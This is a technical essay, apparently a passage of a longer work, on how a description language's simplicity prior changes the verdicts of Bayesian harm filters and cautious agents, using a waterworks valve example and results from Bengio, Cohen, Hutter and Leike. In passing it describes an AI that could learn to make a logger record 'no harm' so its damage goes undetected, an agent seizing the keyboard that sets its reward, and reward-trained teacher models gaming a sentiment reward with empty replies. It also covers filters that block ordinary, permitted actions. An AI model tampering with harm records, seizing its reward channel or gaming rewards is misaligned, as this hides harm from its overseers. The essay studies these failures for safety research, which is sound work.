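Suppose the control system at the waterworks proposes to shut a valve quickly while the pumps are running. Under theory S, the pipes absorb the surge and the probability of a burst main is 0.001. Under theory T, a fast closure triggers water hammer, a pressure wave that travels back along the pipe, and the probability of a burst is 0.4. The theories fit the sensor records equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Both builders use the relative cut-off with an alpha of 0.1 and a harm threshold C of 0.05.

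Hydraulic engineers designed language 1, which has a short word for water hammer. S takes 10 bits and T takes 13, so the odds are 2^3, or 8 to 1, in favour of S. T therefore has a posterior weight of 1/9, or about 0.111, which is just enough to pass the cut-off. The highest probability of harm in the plausible set is 0.4, so the filter blocks the action.

Language 2 is for general use and has no word for water hammer, so the builder has to spell out what sets off the burst. S still takes 10 bits, but T now takes 16. The odds are 64 to 1 in favor of S, and T's weight is 1/65, or about 0.015. T falls below the cut-off, which leaves S as the only theory in the set, so the filter allows the action at an estimated risk of 0.001.

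If T is true, the second filter has accepted a 40 per cent chance of a burst main because its language lacked a word. Its builder used the same data, alpha and C as the first filter's builder and made no arithmetic errors.

The other rules respond differently to the same change:

| Rule | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cut-off, alpha = 0.1 | 0.4, block | 0.001, allow |
| Coverage, beta = 0.9 | 0.4, block | 0.001, allow |
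| Largest product | 0.4, block | 0.4, block |
| Averaging | 0.045, allow | 0.007, allow |

The coverage rule reverses for much the same reason as the relative cut-off. In language 1, S has a weight of 0.889, which is below 0.9, so the rule adds T. In language 2, S has a weight of 0.985, so the set contains only S. The largest-product rule still chooses T in language 2 because T's probability of harm is 400 times that of S, which outweighs the odds of 64 to 1 in favour of S. The rule would switch to S once T's description reached 19 bits, where the odds are 512 to 1, and the rule's estimate of harm would then fall from 0.4 to 0.001 in one step.

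Averaging gives the same verdict in both languages, but that verdict is to allow the action, which is dangerous if T is true.

### Why a cut-off jumps and an average slides

Language 2 made T three bits longer, but a single bit would have been enough to reverse the verdict. Here S stays at 10 bits while T's length varies:

| Length of T, bits | Weight of T | Average harm | Relative cut-off's estimate |
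|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.333 | 0.134 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 0.111 | 0.045 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Each extra bit roughly halves T's weight, and so roughly halves the average probability of harm, because most of that average comes from T. More generally, if a new language moves a share x of the total weight from some theories to others, the average can change by at most x.

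The cut-off rule uses the weights only to decide which theories are in the set. The filter counts T's 0.4 in full while T is in the set, whether T holds a third of the weight or a ninth, and ignores it entirely once T drops out. With two theories and an alpha of 0.1, T drops out when the odds against it pass 9 to 1, or about 3.17 bits.

Averaging can also reverse its verdict. In the table, it blocks the action when T takes 12 bits and allows it at 13, since any rule with a fixed threshold must change its verdict somewhere. An engineer who sees an average of 0.045 against a threshold of 0.05 knows that the decision was close, but a result of 0.001 from the cut-off rule gives no reason to suspect that one bit less would have produced 0.4. The filter could warn of this by also reporting the theories that narrowly missed the set.

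A new language can also cause needless blocking. Suppose S is true and its only rival is F, a theory under which moving any valve makes the pipes resonate and bursts a main with probability 0.3. In language 2, F takes 17 bits and S takes 10, so F has a weight of 1/129. The cut-off excludes it, and the valves work normally. A third builder uses a language designed for earthquake engineering, which has a short word for resonance. F now takes 13 bits and S still takes 10, so F enters the set with a weight of 1/9.

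This filter blocks every valve movement, including the one that would isolate a leaking pipe. The averaging rule's estimate rises only from 0.003 to 0.034, so the rule still allows them all. The third builder also has a lasting problem, because the filter forbids the quickest way to refute F, which is to move a valve and see that nothing bursts.

### The protection a smaller alpha buys

The verdict on the fast closure reversed because alpha was large. The guarantee requires alpha to be below delta times the true theory's prior weight. If T is true and delta is 0.05, alpha must be below 0.05/9 (about 0.0056) in language 1 and below 0.05/65 (about 0.00077) in language 2. The builders' alpha of 0.1 was far too high for either.

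T's weights of 0.111 and 0.015 are well above either of the smaller cut-offs, so T passes in both languages. Both filters then block the fast closure, and the missing word no longer affects the verdict.

The larger of the two values still gives weaker protection in language 2. T is in the set for now, but a run of misleading data could remove it. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of such a failure is at most alpha divided by the true theory's prior weight. With alpha at 0.0056 and a weight of 1/65, that bound is about 36 per cent, instead of the intended 5.

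A builder can protect against a whole family of languages at once. Suppose alpha is small enough for language 1 in the sense that

alpha < delta × 2^(−L_1(true theory))

Any language within c bits of language 1 lengthens the true theory's description by at most c bits, so the theory's weight 2^(−L) falls by at most a factor of 2^c. Dividing alpha by 2^c therefore preserves the guarantee in all of these languages. Kraft's inequality keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1, so scaling them up to sum to 1 cannot lower the true theory's weight.

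Dividing by 2^c may not be enough if the builder starts from a theory's share of a short list, as with the 1/9 for T. A language whose lengths differ from those in language 1 by at most three bits could shorten S to 7 bits and lengthen T to 16. T's share would then be 1/513, 57 times smaller than 1/9. The safe divisor for shares of a list is 2^(2c), or 64 here.

The price of a smaller alpha is that more theories can veto an action. Each theory that passes the cut-off holds at least a share alpha of the running total, so it multiplies that total by at least 1/(1 − alpha). The total can never exceed 1. If the leading theory has weight w_1 and the set contains N theories, then

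w_1 × (1/(1 − alpha))^(N − 1) ≤ 1

With w_1 at one half and alpha at 0.1, the set can hold at most 7 theories. Dividing alpha by 8, to cover languages within three bits, raises the limit to 56. Covering languages within 20 bits raises it to more than seven million. The set may contain fewer theories than the limit, but one alarming theory in it blocks the action.

To keep T in the set under language 2 with a proper guarantee, the builder needs an alpha below 0.00077. Any such alpha also admits F, which has a weight of about 0.008 in the same language, and the filter then blocks every valve movement. T takes 16 bits and F takes 17, and the filter cannot use their weights to distinguish the real danger T describes from the imaginary one F describes.

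If the difference is only a few bits, a smaller alpha seems a reasonable precaution. With a constant like Tromp's 829 bits, alpha would have to shrink by a factor of more than 10^249, and the filter would have to take into account practically every theory anyone could write down.

### How data repay a bad language

Data can also correct the effect of a language, as long as the theories predict them differently. Let D be the information per observation, the average rate at which the log odds climb in favour of the true theory. Mathematicians call this rate the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If a language puts the true theory c bits further behind its rival, the number of observations needed to make up the difference is about

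n ≈ c × ln 2 / D

A handicap of 20 bits is 13.9 nats, so at 0.01 nats per observation it takes about 1,390 observations.

Suppose T also affects a daily sensor check, which is abnormal 14.5 per cent of the time if T is true and 10 per cent of the time if S is true. If T is true, each check provides on average almost exactly 0.01 nats of evidence for it. At that rate, the checks take about 208 days to offset the three bits that language 2 added to T, and nearly four years to offset 20 bits. The earlier check for corroded pipes, with abnormal rates of 40 and 10 per cent, would offset three bits in about a week.

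These are averages, and the actual wait can vary widely when each observation carries little information. After 1,390 of the 0.01-nat checks, the change in the log odds has a mean of 13.9 nats, or 20 bits, and a standard deviation of about 5.5 nats. The true theory therefore has only about an even chance of having made up the 20 bits by then. Allowing for two standard deviations of bad luck would take about 3,000 checks, or more than eight years. If the new language had also shortened the rival theory's description by 20 bits, the handicap would be 40 bits and the average wait would double.

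Rathmanner and Hutter give a more optimistic measure of how much the missing word matters. For a predictor that averages over all theories with a simplicity prior, the expected deviation from the true theory's predictions, summed over all future observations, is at most L × ln 2, where L is the true theory's length. If T is true, this limit is 9.0 nats in language 1 and 11.1 nats in language 2, so the missing word adds only 2.1 nats, however long the system runs.

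This is a strong result for a forecaster who can absorb many small errors. It is less useful for a harm filter, because it limits only the sum of the errors and allows a large one at any moment. A single underestimate at the wrong time could allow the action that bursts the main. The limit also applies to averaging, whereas a cut-off filter can exclude T completely until T's weight has risen enough relative to the other hypotheses to re-enter the set.

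A single observation can sometimes remove the disadvantage of a long description. In another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, a source repeatedly shows the same complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The general limit on prediction errors grows with the length of that description, so it is enormous. Yet after the picture has appeared once, a very short program can describe everything to come, because it only has to copy the picture from the record.

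They suggest using this effect to reduce the influence of the choice of language, by placing existing scientific knowledge before the data. Any language could then borrow words from that record. An engineering manual that explained water hammer would give language 2 most of what it lacked, although the builder would still need bits to refer to it. Picking out one page among a million takes about 20 bits, so referring to a large library can save many bits on a long explanation but few, if any, on a single word.

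If D is zero, S and T give the same probabilities to every sensor reading. Each reading then multiplies both weights by the same amount, so the three bits from the missing word stay in the odds no matter how many years of readings the waterworks collects.

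## Theories that the data so far cannot tell apart

Theories S and T make the same predictions for every sensor reading so far and differ only about a fast closure, which nobody has tried. It is easy to make such a pair from any theory that fits the data, by adding a clause that changes what happens after some event that has not yet occurred. The variant and the original give the same probability to everything seen so far, so they are observationally equivalent up to that point.

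If the clause adds k bits, Bayes' rule gives

P(variant | D) / P(original | D) = 2^(−k) × 1

The likelihood ratio is 1 for any data D in which the event is absent, so the odds against the variant stay at their prior value of 2^k to 1. The value of k depends on the description language.

Suppose the waterworks has never run its pumps on the backup generator, and a variant of S adds that the first generator run will burst a main. In a language with a short word for the generator, this added claim might take 6 bits, which makes the odds 64 to 1 against the variant. In a language that has to describe the generator part by part, it might take 16 bits, which makes the odds 65,536 to 1. Ten years of pumping without the generator would change neither figure, but a single generator run without a burst would refute the variant.

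The largest-product rule's guarantee does not cover pairs of theories that the data so far cannot tell apart. The relative cut-off's guarantee covers them only if alpha is small enough for the true theory, which may be the one with the extra clause.

Researchers have used added clauses to prove one agent safe and to make another useless. Added clauses also explain how a filter can fail to distinguish harm from the record of harm, and why a system trained to imitate people may behave strangely in new situations.

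### Zero reward after an unprecedented event

Cohen and Hutter use the clause for protection. Their Theorem 11 bounds the chance that the agent is the first to cause an event E, and it relies on the variant of the true theory in which all reward stops once E happens.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, as long as the variant is already among its theories. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every theory that a program can run within set limits of time and memory. A program for the variant runs the true theory, checks at each step whether E has happened, and switches to zero reward once it has. Cohen and Hutter set the limits high enough for this extra check, so the variant is included and has some prior weight.

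Until E happens, the variant's weight stays at a fixed fraction, c_E, of the true theory's weight. If beta is close enough to 1, the variant therefore stays in the plausible set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

The paper applies the result to an especially useful event, "an action that the mentor would never take". If a program within the limits can recognise such actions, the chance that the agent ever takes one tends to zero as beta approaches 1.

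Cohen and Hutter say only that c_E is positive, but under a simplicity prior we can infer its rough size. The variant's program is the true theory's program plus a test for E and a switch, so if these additions take k bits, c_E is about 2^(−k).

Suppose a long stretch under the mentor has raised the true theory's weight to one quarter, and beta is 0.99999. If E takes 8 bits to describe, the bound on the chance of failure is 0.00001 × 2^8 × 4, or about 1 per cent. If E takes 14 bits in another language, the bound is about 66 per cent. At 15 bits the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The designers would have to make 1 − beta 64 times smaller to restore the 1 per cent bound at 14 bits.

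The designers never have to define the catastrophe, but how well the agent avoids it depends on how long the definition would be in the agent's description language. "A main bursts" is short in a language built for hydraulic engineers. "The town stops trusting its water" is one line of English but might take thousands of bits in a language of pressures and valve positions. A language based on sensor codes would protect best against events that the sensors show directly, which may not be the events that people most want to avoid.

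Harmless events, such as the first generator run or the first use of a new valve, have variants of the same kind, and the weights of these variants depend on length in the same way. A beta high enough to guard against every 14-bit catastrophe also makes the agent avoid every harmless novelty of 14 bits or fewer.

### A prior that ties an agent to one policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same clause against AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some prior weight to every computable environment and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

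Choose any computable policy, meaning a program that fixes the next action after every possible history. It can be a very bad policy. Let ξ be the average of all the environments under an ordinary simplicity prior. Now define an environment ν that copies ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new prior mixes the two:

ξ' = (1/2) × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

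Here ε is a small positive number. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new prior rules nothing out. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. Their Theorem 7 shows that if an agent has followed the policy so far and would expect, under the ordinary prior, to earn more than ε by continuing, then the policy's next action is the only optimal one under the dogmatic prior.

The proof is short. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the ratio between their weights never moves. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Continuing has the same value, V, under both. Departing is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Therefore

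value of continuing ≥ V > ε

value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

Suppose ε is 1/1024 and the chosen policy is to leave every pump as it is, which earns 0.01. A better policy would earn 0.9 under the ordinary prior. Under the dogmatic prior, switching to it is worth only 0.9/1025, or about 0.0009, so the agent leaves the pumps alone. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent is rewarded for predicting a string of zeros and ones. The dogmatic prior can make the agent follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

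The invariance theorem gives little reassurance here. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of the translators between the ordinary machine and the bad machine that produces the dogmatic prior.

| Translator | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|
| To run the bad machine on the ordinary one | K(U) + K(policy) + K(ε) + a constant |
| To run the ordinary machine on the bad one | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

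With ε at 1/1024, the second bound is 10 bits, or 11 if we use the proof's weight of ε/2. Any theory is therefore at most 10 or 11 bits longer on the bad machine than on the ordinary one. The agent may still never depart from the policy, so a short translator in that direction is not a safeguard.

A short translator in the other direction is a better test, because a machine built around a complicated policy needs a long translator. But "do nothing" is a very short program, so a language built around it could have short translators both ways and pass the test that Rathmanner and Hutter suggest for a natural language. Leike and Hutter also point out that such tests only move the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

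Their theorem is about agents that maximise reward. A harm filter doesn't choose actions, so how the theorem applies to it has to be inferred. Suppose a theory agrees with the ordinary theories about every action on an approved list, but gives every other action a probability of harm of 1. If the description language gives this theory half the total weight, the averaging rule estimates a probability of harm of at least 0.5 for every unlisted action, and the worst-case rules estimate 1. With any reasonable threshold, all of these rules block every unlisted action. Nobody then sees what an unlisted action does, so the theory's weight never changes.

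It would be harder to get a harm filter to stop blocking than to get AIXI to abandon its policy. Once AIXI expects almost no reward from its policy, it has little to lose by departing from it. A harm filter compares the probability of harm with the threshold C and ignores the consequences of inaction, so it would keep blocking even if the town were running out of water.

Cautious rules can also block an action when the language makes the harmful theory too long to change the averaging rule's decision. Suppose there are only two theories, one that gives the action no risk and a variant with an extra clause that makes harm certain. With C at 0.05, the averaging rule blocks the action only if the clause takes 4 bits or fewer. A relative cut-off with an alpha of 10^−5 blocks it if the clause takes 16 bits or fewer.

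A language can also make a real danger long to describe, so that the prior gives it too little weight. The filter then lets the dangerous action through, which produces data that could correct the prior, but possibly through an accident such as a burst main. When the filter is too cautious, it blocks the action and no such evidence appears. People can still supply the evidence, because the filter controls only the actions that pass through it. If an operator opens an unlisted valve by hand and no harm follows, the result refutes the theory that predicted harm.

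### Harm that occurred and harm on record

A harm filter learns about harm from records, and records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of what the harm variable in the data means. Under the first, it equals 1 when harm has occurred, and under the second, when somebody or something has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative odds stay at the prior odds.

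When the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong theory, because the data come from the record. Suppose a main bursts and a faulty logger enters "no harm". If the correct theory gives that entry a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one gives it a probability close to 1, the entry shifts the odds by about ten bits against the correct theory. An AI system that learned to cause such entries could do damage that its filter would never detect.

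Bengio and colleagues suggest using the relative cut-off to prevent the first failure. As alpha approaches zero, the probability that both theories remain in the plausible set until the recording fails approaches 1. If tampering with the record is a harm under the first theory, the filter can block the first attempt. The argument does not extend to a second attempt, because the first theory may no longer be in the plausible set by then.

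How small alpha must be again depends on the description language, although the paper does not discuss this. In a language close to machine code, describing recorded harm might take only 20 bits, enough to point to one place in the computer's memory, while describing harm to people might take thousands. No usable alpha would then keep the first theory in the set. In English, "harm" is shorter than "harm recorded in the log", so a description language that includes ordinary words should make it much easier to keep that theory.

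Cohen and Hutter describe the same ambiguity in rewards. An agent might have one theory in which its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and another in which its reward is how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to test which theory is right. The pessimistic agent judges that plan by whichever theory gives it the lower value, and the second theory would give it a low value because the operators would presumably be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and do not claim that it settles the matter.

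The 2026 Scientist AI proposal addresses the problem at the point where data enter the system, by treating data from most sources only as reports. The log entry becomes "the logger reported no harm", and whether harm occurred is a separate hidden variable whose probability the system infers. A false entry can then lower the system's trust in the logger instead of its belief in the burst.

This helps only if the system treats the logger as a source that can be wrong. Direct measurements are entered as facts, so the problem would return if a faulty sensor's readings were entered that way. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors may occasionally happen, and call for data checks and for withholding answers when uncertainty is high. They also assume that the system will favor the hidden facts over rival explanations, because one fact can explain many reports, and that the distinction between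 facts and reports will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They describe both as premises that experiments must test. They write that the wider problem of getting an AI system to reveal everything it knows is "not fully resolved".

### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

Companies often train language models with rewards while keeping them close to a base model that predicts human text. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence an observer would collect that the trained model, not the base model, was choosing the words.

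Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a limit on this divergence can give little protection in new situations. They assume that the base model is a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many theories about how some trusted people act.

For each of those theories there is a variant in which people behave as before until a new event E, then switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the clause takes k bits, the imitator must keep at least a 2^(−k) share of its weight on such a switch, because nothing that people did before E counts against it. A system trained for reward can adopt the policy once E happens. The imitator then gives any sequence of the system's actions at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the policy gives it, so the divergence is at most k bits. Theorem 1 states what the clause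 has to contain:

divergence in bits < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × q) + d

U is the reward function, v is the level of reward to beat, and q is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers routine code, such as a search through possible plans. Since every K is a length in the chosen language, the switch would have a short description in a language that could state U and E briefly.

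The bound does not depend on the amount of data about the trusted people. More data help only because simple events are no longer unprecedented once they have happened. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The paper compares finding the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with finding one in the second month of their life.

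Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The base model played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained from it played the teacher. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The teacher had a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it learned too little.

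The teachers learned to give empty replies. A silent teacher tends to produce a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Teachers with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. The first few empty replies used most of the budget. After that, the base model gave further empty replies a higher probability, so they used almost none of it. Teachers with 10 nats could not make every reply empty, but they still used nearly all of their budget trying to.

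The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Pair | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model of people but moved more than 10 nats away from how people actually behave.

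The result supports the claim that an imitator allows simple behaviour that people would not show, and that training for reward finds it. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a description language. The conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

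The proposed remedy is the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021. It gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in its plausible set assigns to that action. If the set includes the true theory of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the people, and cannot do anything they would never do.

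In a new situation, though, the theories may disagree so much that the cautious imitator gives little probability to any action, and the system has to ask for help. The cube of the probability of asking has a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this imitator for a large model, and could not include it in their experiment.

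### Blocked trials and missing data

In the earlier example of the earthquake engineers' language, the odds were 8 to 1 against F, the theory that moving any valve bursts a main with probability 0.3. With alpha at 0.001, F stays in the plausible set until the odds pass 999 to 1. Each valve movement without a burst would multiply the odds against F by about 1.4, so 14 of them would remove F from the set. But the filter blocks the first movement, so the odds stay at 8 to 1.

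The description language set the odds that led the filter to block the trials, and without trials there are no data to correct those odds. Yet there is some reason to block the trials, because if F is true, the chance of 14 movements without a burst is less than 1 per cent. Someone would have to risk a burst to find out whether F is true.

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to the same cause. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but learns little about actions it never takes, so the bias in its prior remains. They discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration, whose average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the description language. To achieve this, BayesExp must try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which a harm filter is meant to prevent. It can also meet this standard by falling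 into a trap, because every later choice there is poor and the best of them is easy to find.

Safer trials can help indirectly. The engineers could move a spare valve on a test rig many times without a burst, which would refute F as stated but not a version of F that exempts test rigs. If the exemption takes 7 bits, the odds against the new version are 1,024 to 1, just enough to remove it from the plausible set. If the language has a short word for a test rig, so the exemption takes only 3 bits, the odds are 64 to 1 and the filter keeps blocking.

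### Deferring to a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit overcaution. The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter, whose agent decides at every step whether to hand control to the mentor. The agent samples one theory of the world and one of the mentor according to their posterior weights, then calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin.

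One demonstration by a mentor can be enough to refute a theory. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above some positive minimum. If the mentor causes E and a positive reward follows, that reward refutes the variant with zero reward after E, however much weight the variant had under the chosen language. Theories that predict harm only some of the time, such as F, would take several demonstrations to discredit.

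Corollaries 6 and 7 imply that the agent eventually matches the mentor and seldom defers, but it can satisfy both results without learning about actions the mentor never takes. If the mentor never runs the pumps on the generator, for example, the agent can avoid the generator forever. As the agent defers less often, the mentor also has fewer chances to demonstrate something new.

The agent can still surpass its mentor at things the mentor has tried. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and one half. For any value of beta, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect similar gains elsewhere, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have observed.

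The mentor also takes on the risk. Theorem 11 limits only what the agent causes, so if the generator is dangerous, the mentor's demonstration would burst the main. With a harm filter, somebody would likewise have to carry out the action that the filter blocked.

Another possible reply is that the predictions of all credible theories eventually converge. Cohen and Hutter prove a result of this kind, which they call the merging of top opinions. With probability 1, the greatest difference between the true theory's predictions and those of any theory in the coverage set tends to zero. The result covers predictions about the entire future, so it seems to rule out a lasting false alarm.

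But these predictions are about what will happen under the agent's and mentor's actual behaviour. If neither will ever cause E, the true theory and its zero-reward variant make identical predictions about that future. They have merged in the sense of the proof, even though they still differ on what would follow E. A further lemma extends the agreement to another policy, but only if the agent keeps giving that policy's actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives them. An action that the agent never takes fails this condition.

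A stronger convergence result would undermine Theorem 11. If ordinary data could gradually remove the false variant about the generator, they could also remove the variant that guards against a real catastrophe, because neither event has occurred and the data bear on both variants in the same way.

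## How theories are divided and which scale is used

A description language determines both the weight of each theory and what counts as one theory. Suppose closing the valve quickly may break one of four joints in the main. A language with a general word for "joint" can state this hazard as one theory, while a language with names only for the individual joints needs four. If all four theories are observationally equivalent so far and give the same probability of a burst, they are variants of one hazard.

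Say the single hazard theory has a posterior weight of 0.12 and puts the probability of a burst at 0.4. The only other theory, under which the closure is safe, has a weight of 0.88 and puts it at 0.001. Naming one of four joints takes two bits, so each of the four variants has a quarter of the hazard's weight, or 0.03. The total is still 0.12. With alpha at 0.1 and beta at 0.9, the rules give these estimates of the probability of harm:

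| Rule | One hazard theory | Four variants | 55 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cut-off | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Averaging | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The relative cut-off keeps the hazard theory when it is a single theory, with 12 per cent of the total. When it is split into four variants, the first holds 0.03 out of 0.91, or about 3 per cent, and the others hold even less, so all four are dropped. If it were split into only two, both would also be dropped, because the first would hold 0.06 out of 0.94.

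The coverage rule starts with the safe theory, which has a weight of 0.88, adds one variant of the hazard to reach 0.91, and stops. One variant is enough to represent the hazard, since all the variants give the same probability of harm. However finely the hazard is divided, the rule includes at least one variant, because the theories it leaves out always total less than 0.10 and the hazard's variants total 0.12.

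The largest-product rule compares the safe theory's product, 0.88 × 0.001 = 0.00088, with 0.048 divided by the number of variants. It selects the hazard with up to 54 variants and the safe theory with 55 or more.

Dividing the safe theory has the opposite effect. If a language splits it into 100 variants of 0.0088 each, the hazard theory ranks first with 0.12. The relative cut-off always keeps the top-ranked theory, and here it excludes every safe variant, so the filter relies entirely on a theory that is probably false.

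Programming languages routinely produce such variants because programmers can write the same calculation in many ways. A builder cannot simply delete the duplicates, because no general method can tell whether two programs always give the same output. Asking people for the weights does not avoid the problem, since their answers also depend on how the options are listed.

### What duplicates do to the guarantees

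The relative cut-off's guarantee still holds when a theory is split into variants, but only with a smaller alpha. The proof by Bengio and colleagues applies to whichever entry in the list of theories is true, and alpha must be below delta times that entry's prior weight. Suppose the hazard's prior weight is 0.12 and delta is 0.05. Alpha must then be below 0.006 if the hazard is listed as a single theory, but below 0.0015 if it is split into four variants with a prior weight of 0.03 each.

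The entries can include duplicates, because the proof shows only that the true entry's weight is unlikely to fall very far. The proof adds up the weights of all the entries, and a duplicate counts as another term in the sum.

The largest-product rule depends on a stronger result for independent data, that the true theory's weight tends to 1. This result requires all the theories to be distinct, because if the list held two copies of the true theory, the ratio of their weights would never change and neither weight could tend to 1.

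Exact copies of a theory do no lasting damage to the harm estimate, because once the heaviest copy outweighs every rival, the rest of the proof works for that copy. Lasting damage comes from theories that predict the same observations but assign different probabilities to harm. Suppose the true theory gives harm a probability of 0.4 and its weight settles at 0.1, while a second such theory gives harm a probability of 0.1 and holds the remaining 0.9 of the weight. Weight times harm probability is 0.04 for the true theory and 0.09 for the second, so the rule keeps selecting the second and estimating the risk at a quarter of its true value.

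### Adding up the alarming theories

One remedy is to stop testing theories one at a time and ask how much posterior weight, in total, puts the probability of harm above C:

M = the sum of P(theory | D) over all theories with P(harm | action, theory, D) > C

The filter blocks the action if M exceeds a chosen limit, gamma. With C at 0.05, M is 0.12 in the example, whether the hazard is expressed as one theory, four or 55. A gamma of 0.05 therefore blocks the fast closure in all three cases.

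M is also fairly easy to estimate if the system can draw theories at random according to their posterior weights. In 1,000 draws, about 120 would put the risk above C, give or take 10. The system doesn't need to find the highest-ranked theories or put them in order.

The total-mass rule can still give a different result if a language replaces a probability within one theory with separate theories for each outcome. Suppose the hazard theory gives a probability of 0.4 because a surge strong enough to burst the main follows 40 per cent of fast closures. A more detailed language could divide it into two theories about the next closure: one with a weight of 0.048, in which the surge comes and the main certainly bursts, and one with a weight of 0.072, in which there is no surge and no burst. M then falls from 0.12 to 0.048, and the filter allows the closure. If a language divided every theory this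 way, M would equal the average probability of harm.

### Percentiles and tails

The total-mass rule is a percentile test. M is at most 0.05 exactly when the 95th percentile of the probability of harm, measured across the posterior, is at most C. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have used similar tests for years. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes the criterion that Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010. It chooses the policy that can promise the highest reward level y:

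maximise y such that P(expected reward ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − epsilon

Epsilon here corresponds to gamma. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) equates the criterion with value at risk, a measure also common in finance, and notes that it becomes an ordinary worst case at the most extreme confidence level. For a harm filter, that means setting gamma to zero, so that any theory with nonzero weight can block an action.

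Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works in every case. A harm filter's task is easier because it checks one proposed action at a time. Delage and Mannor also give an approximate method whose error shrinks with the square root of epsilon × N, where N is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. If some action is untried, N is zero and the result gives no assurance, although untried actions are where a harm filter most needs it.

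A percentile also does not reflect how bad the cases beyond it are. A theory that puts the risk just above C counts as much towards M as one that makes disaster certain. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem by averaging over the whole tail. In the example, the highest-risk 20 per cent of the posterior consists of 0.12 from the hazard theory and 0.08 from the safe theory, so the average there is (0.12 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.001) / 0.20, or 0.24. Dividing the hazard theory into equivalent variants does not change this average.

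Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe this measure as a contest with an adversary who may change the probabilities within a budget. For a 20 per cent tail, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to five, as long as the total stays at 1. Raising the hazard's weight from 0.12 to 0.60 gives the same 0.24. The measure therefore already allows for a prior that has lowered a theory's posterior weight by up to a factor of five, or about 2.3 bits.

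Rigter and colleagues apply the measure to an agent's total reward, so the adversary can change both the weights of the theories and the chances within each theory. Their example is a taxi company that does not know the day's traffic conditions and faces random delays at traffic lights. For a single harm that either happens or does not, their measure is the average probability of harm divided by the tail's share, up to a maximum of 1. A filter using this measure would be equivalent to the averaging rule with a threshold five times lower, and dividing the theories differently would not change its decisions.

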